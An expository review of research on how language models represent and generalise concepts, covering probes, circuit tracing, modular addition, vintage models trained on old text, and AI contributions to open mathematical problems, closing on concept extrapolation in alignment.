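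A linear probe is one way to find a feature. The researcher collects activations from texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, then fits a list of weights **w** and a number *b* so that the score **w** · **x** + *b* is positive when the activations **x** come from a text involving the concept and negative otherwise. In two dimensions, with **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the point (3, 1) scores 4 and the point (1, 3) scores −2. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds features without labelled texts. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list, and researchers work out what each item represents from the texts that activate it.

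A probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. The probe may also have detected something that accompanies the concept, such as "person" instead of "politician". To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. They can strengthen a feature, remove it, or replace its value with one from another prompt.

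*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence about its ordinary role.

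Othello provides better evidence. Researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict moves, and probes could then read the state of every square from its activations with near-perfect accuracy. When the researchers altered the representation of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using that representation to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' Othello network also chose legal moves, but it confused different boards when it had to learn a new task. An intervention can show that a model uses a concept in the task tested, but whether the model uses it in other tasks has to be tested separately.

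### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a learned method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

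Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 converts each number into an angle. At the lowest possible frequency, each increase of 1 adds 1/113 of a full turn, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. These add up to 401.4°, which is the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from 126.

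The network has the sine and cosine of each angle and needs those of the sum. It gets them from the identities

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle of one step. In the example, the first line gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4°. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by

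cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. But at the lowest frequency, 12 and 14 score 0.998, barely less than the right answer, 13. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies, at which one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. With equal weights, 13 gets a total of 5, while 12 and 14 get about −2.

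Interventions support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions significantly worse, while removing everything else improved them, reducing the average loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the method developed. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. It built the circular method over the next 8,000 passes, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For a long time, the network had much of a general method but still failed the test for it, so a bad score is weaker evidence that a mechanism is missing than it seems.

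The circular method is a real rule, but the network can apply it only to addition modulo 113. The angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn, and the network has no way to receive a different modulus, so it could not add hours on an ordinary clock. Training also doesn't always produce the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for this task. Similar methods do appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to add numbers in pictures also learned periodic features and used trigonometric identities to combine them.

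### Features that work in several settings

Commercial models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building an approximate copy with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to trace how features influenced each other, then tested the results by changing activations in Claude itself.

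In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the mechanism that seemed multilingual, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language.

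The swaps are good evidence that one mechanism handles all three languages, although the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed. The sharing is also incomplete, since features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language and English acted as a kind of default. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

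#### Addition outside arithmetic

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group computes the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The two results combine to give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in texts that contain no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

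This is some of the best evidence that a model can apply a concept outside its usual setting. Nothing in the citation indicates that addition is relevant, yet Claude used part of its addition mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it recognises that it should add, or how it recognises which numbers to add. They also don't know how unusual the setting was, since citations of this kind are fairly common in the public datasets they examined.

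Claude could not describe this method. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A model's correct explanation of a procedure is therefore poor evidence that it follows that procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. They describe the cases as existence proofs. The results show that a commercial model can have shared mechanisms, but not how many of its concepts work this way.

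### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can have forms of understanding. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects:

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
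| Conceptual | A feature that unites different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's representation of the board |
| Principled | A compact circuit that produces many facts from one rule | Modular addition on a circle |

The tiers apply to mechanisms, so one model can reach the top tier on one task and rely on memorised text for another. Classifying mechanisms is more useful than asking whether language models in general understand.

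But a higher tier doesn't guarantee that a concept will work in more settings. The bridge feature is in the lowest tier and responds to many languages and to pictures, while the addition circuit is in the highest and handles only one modulus. Beckmann and Queloz also make a distinction that is closer to the question here. They call understanding crystallised if the model learned the rule in training, and fluid if it can find a new rule for a new problem. Modular addition is crystallised. For fluid understanding, they point to the ARC puzzles, on which they say language models usually do worse than people, although o3 has solved most of the original set.

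### Encoding a map without being able to use it

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use a structure first encountered in the prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid, one per square, and took a random walk between neighbouring squares. The prompt listed the words in the order the walk visited them and didn't mention a grid.

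As the walk went on, the models' internal representations of the words came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers call a representation deployable if it helps cause the model's response, and inert if it can be read from the activations but does not affect the response.

Four openly available models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, could reliably continue the walk with a word from a neighbouring square. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

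A second task required the models to use the grid for something new. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The models then had to apply the rule to another word. Accuracy reached about 40% on the small grid and was generally lower on larger ones. For a rule that moved only one square, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%.

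Working out the rule can't have been the models' main obstacle, because some of them scored above 75% on the small grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The grid was also less visible in the activations when the same words appeared in the examples, which suggests that the models did not carry it over from the walk.

It is less clear that the models had learned a map of the grid that they could carry over. Attention mixes information from nearby positions, so words that often occur together could end up with similar representations even in a model with no overall map. Such a model could still continue the walk. If so, the models failed partly at learning the structure, not only at using it.

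Reasoning models did better, but not consistently. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models solved some problems when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Given an explicit map, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the test didn't check whether they had put the words in the right squares. These are 2025 models, and many people would also struggle to find a grid in a list of 1,500 words. Still, this is a clear case of a model applying a rule to a structure it is given but failing to do so when it has to infer the same structure.

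### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest that ordinary training tends to produce fractured representations, in which a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept. They also expect these representations to be entangled, so that changing one thing affects others that should be independent. They compare this to badly organised software, with the same logic copied into many files.

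Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The researchers trained a second network of the same design, in the ordinary way, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

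By any test of their output, the two networks draw the skull equally well, but they are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it. Changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. Only the Picbreeder network could easily be adapted to draw a different face.

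This shows that a network can perform perfectly without a well-organised representation, but not that language models have the same fault. The trained network learned from one picture, so nothing in its data indicated that skulls are generally symmetrical. The Picbreeder network descended from simpler symmetrical images that people had selected, and people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, and list this as a future experiment.

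The evidence here about language models comes mostly from their behaviour. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three attempts. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but nobody knows whether it has a single counting mechanism or just more mechanisms than GPT-3. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. When it changed "I" to "you", it also changed "am" to "are", which it had been told to leave alone. A preference for grammatical text would explain this failure even if the model used the same mechanism to replace numbers and words.

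The skull also complicates the argument from compression. The shortest description of one skull need not have separate parts for the mouth and the eyes, because they never move in the data, so a compact representation can be hard to adapt. If Kumar and colleagues are right, this difficulty will matter most on subjects with little training text, where a model can't make up for a missing general concept with many special cases.

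### One fact, six kinds of question

More direct evidence of fracture in language models comes from *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* by Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026). They tested 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats each, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They followed a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model through 105 saved stages of training.

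If the model stored each fact once, learning it in one format should make it available in every other format the model could handle. In 47.9% of testable cases, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the expected stage. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. Some of these failures may simply reflect limited ability with the format, because the researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right.

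They then searched four finished models for small groups of components that supported one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo 2, switching off such a group reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Because the search selected groups with this property, it shows that format-specific components exist and matter, but it doesn't rule out shared ones.

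Written reasoning seems to overcome some of this separation. Models that wrote out their reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost when the components for the format in use were switched off. Switching off components for other formats hurt their accuracy more than it hurt that of models answering directly. Reasoning may therefore help partly by letting a model retrieve a fact in a way it learned for another kind of question.

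All six formats are ordinary ways of asking for a fact. If a model's knowledge is partly separate even between these formats, a correct answer in a familiar format is weak evidence that the model can recall the fact in an unfamiliar one.

### Do several mechanisms count against understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general circuits, which work in parallel and jointly determine the output. They don't think this rules out understanding, since people also rely on shortcuts. But they argue that people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler, more unified explanations, and that models lack comparable central control. If so, we can't tell from good performance whether a model is using a general principle or many shallow rules, which makes the model harder to trust.

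The number of mechanisms matters less than how they are related. The five frequencies in modular addition are parts of one method, and Claude's estimate of a sum and its calculation of the last digit are parts of another. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's addition as an example of fractured rules, but it doesn't fit their own definition well, because Claude uses the same 6-and-9 feature for sums, citations and astronomical tables. A better example is a model that stores separate copies of a fact for different question formats. This is evidence against understanding, because the model may have no copy for a new setting.

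A model can also have competing mechanisms for answering the same question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made Claude answer "Sacramento", which shows that the two-step route influenced the answer. On the original question, the shortcut does no harm because both routes lead to Austin.

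Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it when the two give different answers. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it has absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions". A model can therefore have the general concept and still fail in an unfamiliar setting, because the shortcuts it learned in familiar ones remain active.

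The same thing may happen when a model adds in base 9. For 27 + 62, a mechanism like Claude's would estimate a sum near 90 and look up 7 + 2 to get a last digit of 9. Both parts support the base-10 answer, 89, instead of the correct one, 100. Researchers could test this by tracing the lookup feature while a model does base-9 sums, then suppressing that feature. If the model then answered correctly, it would already have had a more general method. If it gave no sensible answer, it probably had only the base-10 method.

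## Models with historical training data and AI work on open problems

Changing a rule makes a memorised answer wrong. Limiting training data by date can also prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, and it does so for a whole body of knowledge. A vintage language model trains only on text from before a chosen date, so later discoveries should be new to it, and researchers can compare its answers with them.

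At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and checking whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (“Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?”) that Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which a system would receive the knowledge that preceded a major discovery, such as physics before 1905, and would have to solve the problems that led to it.

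Zahavy argues that a language model could never invent the premise that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein published that premise in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could find it in its training text. The model would still have to find equations that fit the premise, which took Einstein years. A 1906 cutoff would test Zahavy's claim better, because the training text would include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, but not the premise.

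### Python for a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights, the largest they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests overall, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

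Nobody had built a digital computer in 1930, so programming is a good test of how far such a model can go beyond its training text. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of vintage and modern models HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. A model passed an exercise if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

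In the most interesting success, the prompt gave a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for a function that decodes it. talkie copied the encoding function and changed one character, replacing + 5 with − 5. Levine and colleagues think this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

Books from before 1931 discuss ciphers and subtraction but contain no Python, so talkie may have carried a concept over to a new notation. This result alone is weak evidence, though, because a model that copies an example and makes small random changes could produce the minus sign by chance, given enough attempts. The result also involved some luck. If letters are numbered from 0, "c" is 2, and subtracting 5 gives −3. Python defines the remainder of −3 divided by 26 as 23, which is the correct letter, "x". In C the remainder is −3, so the same change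 would have failed. To test whether talkie had connected decoding with subtraction, researchers could count how often it changes the sign when asked for a second encoding function.

### Modern physics from a model of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something closer to Hassabis's proposal. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts described phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell whether gravity or the lift's acceleration is holding them to the floor.

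The model's answer on the photoelectric effect came closest to being right. According to 张, it suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 explanation that light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency. But the model did not develop the idea, and it failed most of the time. 张 says it mostly imitated the language of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

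Even the near miss may have come partly from old books in the training data. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century writers often discussed his theory, usually to reject it. A model could produce "separate pulses" by mixing their descriptions of particles and waves. The model's failure with the lift is also weak evidence for Zahavy's specific claim. The prompt supplied the thought experiment that he thinks a language model could not come up with, and the model still could not derive the theory from it.

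An experiment on astronomy gives some idea of how often near misses occur by accident. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a model with 110 million weights on general books, after filtering out astronomy and references to a moving Earth. A second version received further training on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other writers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Each version produced 1,680 completions, 15 for each of 112 prompts. A moving Earth appeared in 8.3% of the first version's completions and 5.7% of the second's.

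If these completions had come from reasoning about the planets, the version trained on astronomy should have produced more of them. About 94% of the output was only partly coherent, and the filter may have missed some references to a moving Earth. A researcher who reads enough text like this with the later theory in mind will find sentences that resemble it.

A confident tone is also a poor sign that a model has understood something. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model only on Classical Chinese. It used expressions of doubt in 8.3% of answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. In its training text, "this foolish minister does not know" is a polite formula that often comes before a detailed answer. The percentages come from a single training run, but they show how a model can learn expressions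 of doubt without using them where doubt is appropriate.

### Leakage from the future

These experiments work only if researchers can keep later text out of the training data, which has proved difficult. An earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The current version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

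Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, developed ways to measure this leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913. They then used Wikipedia's timelines to collect 2,344 events that took place between 1700 and 2025.

Luo and colleagues first measured how surprised each model was by a description of an event and its year. They added up −log₂ *p* for every token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and divided by the length of the text in bytes. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise began to rise around the cutoff date for vintage models and was higher afterwards, but it stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. A few leaked documents would hardly change these averages,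 so they also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Lenient marking required an answer to give some correct information that was not in the question, and strict marking also required the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff: strict, lenient | Events after the cutoff: strict, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2%, 20.3% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
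| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6%, 13.5% | 0.0%, 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of what has leaked into it. TypewriterLM got 20.3% of the earlier events right under lenient marking and 0.6% of the later ones. If it recalls leaked events as easily as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events are in its training data. The real share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall. It could also be lower, since the question describes the event and the model may guess the rest.

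Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date a periodical by the year it began. A journal that started in 1890 and was still appearing in 1964 would pass a filter for pre-1914 text.

Later knowledge can also get into a model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Hla fine-tuned GPT-1900 on answers written by modern language models, which is a serious problem for a test of whether it can discover modern physics. Luo and colleagues built their training answers from passages written before 1914. Each answer could use only words from its passage and from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

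### How much a small model's failure can show

Vintage models also do badly on tasks that require no discovery. GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights, answered 36.7% of the easy questions and 23.9% of the hard ones correctly on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77.4% and 51.6%. A model that does no better than guessing on hard school questions was unlikely to derive general relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence about what a more capable model could do.

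Building a much better vintage model is difficult because the supply of old text is limited and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. In April 2026 the team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind the leading models of late 2026.

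The tests' modern wording causes part of the gap in scores. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and removed the questions that required modern knowledge. They then had Claude rewrite questions in an older setting and style, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
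|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

This comparison has the control that the base-9 tests lacked. Only the modern models did worse on the older versions, whereas every model should have done worse if those versions were just harder. Qwen lost 12 points when scenes of cooking, fishing and family life were moved back a few centuries, although it had presumably trained on plenty of old books. The rewritten set had fewer than half as many questions as the other, so the exact differences are uncertain, but familiarity with the setting clearly mattered.

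### Taking the names away

Researchers can also hide a known discovery from a modern model by rewording it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. The model received two competing explanations and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. In one case, it had to choose between relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept an undetectable substance called the ether.

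The test used three historical cases and two that the researchers had invented. The model answered each case 12 times under each of three conditions. The first kept the real names, the second replaced every name with an arbitrary one, and the third also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
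|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that, on these cases, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was the exception, which they attribute to its formula, because (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, the model's accuracy with the names replaced was only about 35%.

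However, recall can't explain everything, because the model also got 83% on the invented cases when they had meaningful names, and it could not have memorised those. Besides identifying a famous episode, a name tells the reader what sort of thing a quantity is. A physicist might also struggle if "velocity" and "ether" became arbitrary labels. Replacing the real names with other meaningful ones would separate the effect of recall from the effect of knowing what the quantities are. The test also repeats the same five cases, so it is too small to support a general conclusion.

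### Erdős's unit distance problem

Researchers can test a model on an open problem without limiting its training data to before a cutoff date or disguising the problem, because the answer is not in any model's training data. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about one such problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier.

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a plane. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives almost 2*n* pairs. You can get more pairs by choosing a different distance and rescaling the grid so that this distance becomes 1. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², a point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of 5, so shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives almost 6*n* pairs. A distance of √325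 gives even more, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so a point well inside the grid has 24 others at that distance.

With better and better choices, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, but more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could exceed that limit. The refutation describes arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number and *n* can be as large as you like.

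The new arrangements use algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the whole numbers. Erdős's grid already uses a simple case of this. If you allow numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 equals (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Since 325 is 5 × 5 × 13, you can combine these factors in several ways, and each way gives a different set of points at a distance of √325. The model's construction replaces the numbers *a* + *bi* with larger number systems, which have many more combinations, and then maps the results onto the plane.

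Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the study of simulated orbits, regards the result as real conceptual progress. According to 张, he thinks the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than succeeding through simple brute force. But he also thinks it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein, whose breakthrough seemed to come from nowhere.

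The mathematics supports both parts of this judgement. Number theory had been part of the problem from the start, so the model extended a known connection between two fields. But mathematicians had known about the larger number systems for decades, and nobody had used them to settle the question. The result is one of the strongest examples of understanding so far, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only use concepts in ways they have often encountered.

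### A result whose origin is harder to judge

Some solutions reveal little about how the model found them. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and posted in July 2026. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists it among recent AI contributions.

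The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial function, which takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches area or volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial function undoes the original one. A counterexample is a set of formulas that anyone can check with algebra software. But readers can't tell from the formulas alone whether the model had a new idea about why the conjecture should fail or searched through a large family of candidates.

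### Discoveries and facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu and colleagues studied how training data affects a model's ability to make discoveries. They start from a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 belong to species you have caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species you haven't caught is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a body of training text, the text probably leaves out many related facts.

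Kalai and Vempala had earlier used this estimate to explain why language models make false statements. If a model's probabilities match the frequency of facts in the world, it has to give some probability to statements it has never encountered, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that new discoveries must also come from these unseen statements. They assume that some of them are plausible enough to count as candidates. If a share γ of the candidates a model produces are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false candidate. For example, if a tenth are true, it makes one discovery for every nine false candidates.

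The researchers tested this by fine-tuning two openly available models to predict the formulas of new materials. The models received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal structure without its composition. All the training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models made more correct predictions as that share rose. The researchers found the same effect when models had to choose an edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity.

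Accuracy rose with the number of element combinations that appeared only once in the training set, even when the researchers kept the totals at 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations. In one training set every combination appeared twice, while in others up to 4,000 appeared once and the rest appeared more often. A greater variety of combinations therefore does not seem to explain the improvement. The advantage disappeared when the models trained on the same examples three or five times, which fits the idea that repetition encourages memorising. New materials may also tend to come from little-studied combinations of elements, in which case the training sets with many single examples resembled the test more closely.

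When the researchers tested the models on unseen materials from the same database version as the training data, false predictions increased along with correct ones. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at predicting materials, and the number of single examples in their training no longer made a difference, but adding DNA examples to the materials data helped somewhat.

"Discovery" here means reproducing the exact formula of a recorded material, a much smaller step than inventing a theory. The models extended a familiar kind of pattern to new cases in the same field. The results therefore explain how training data can help a model go beyond the facts in that data, but not how a model could carry an idea from one field to another, as in the refutation of Erdős's conjecture.

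### What successes leave out

A correct solution to an open problem shows that a system used the necessary concepts correctly at least once when it could not have copied the answer. Published successes are a poor guide to how reliably it can do so. A laboratory that solves 50 problems can publish the same 50 proofs whether it tried 60 problems or 1,000, but solving 50 out of 60 would indicate a far greater ability.

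People also influence which problems a model attempts. Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the Jacobian problem. A person who knows the field can pick a question that existing methods might settle, and picking such questions is part of how scientists apply concepts in new places. 张 sees choosing problems as the main remaining weakness of AI systems, which are increasingly good at finding patterns but not at judging which anomalies deserve years of work.

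Open-ended research lacks the agreed standard for a solution that mathematics has, so a system can pass a test without having found anything. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a simple example. Scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables whose future values can be predicted from their current ones. A description that sets every variable to zero allows perfect prediction, because the next value is always zero. It passed the usual test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When the researchers also required a description to preserve chosen measurements of the original system, it failed on all 129.

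Mathematicians often want a proof to improve their understanding of the subject, and even an important, correct proof may not do that. A long proof can use a concept correctly in an unfamiliar setting and still leave readers unable to say why the theorem is true or where else the method might work. People who solve a problem usually learn something about both questions, so a solution has traditionally been good evidence that somebody understands the subject better. It is weaker evidence when a model produces the proof, for much the same reason that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a student.

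## Whether moral and safety concepts carry over to new situations

Developers train models to be honest and to avoid harming people, but the training can include only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used. Much of the training consists of ordinary conversations, while the same model may later manage someone's files or test a company's security, where harm can look quite different. A model that misapplies "harm" in an unfamiliar setting may injure someone, which is more serious than the wrong answer it would give by misapplying "mammal". Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore care a lot about whether concepts transfer.

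### Extending a concept when the world changes

Stuart Armstrong regards carrying concepts over to new situations as the central problem of alignment. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending those concepts to the new situation.

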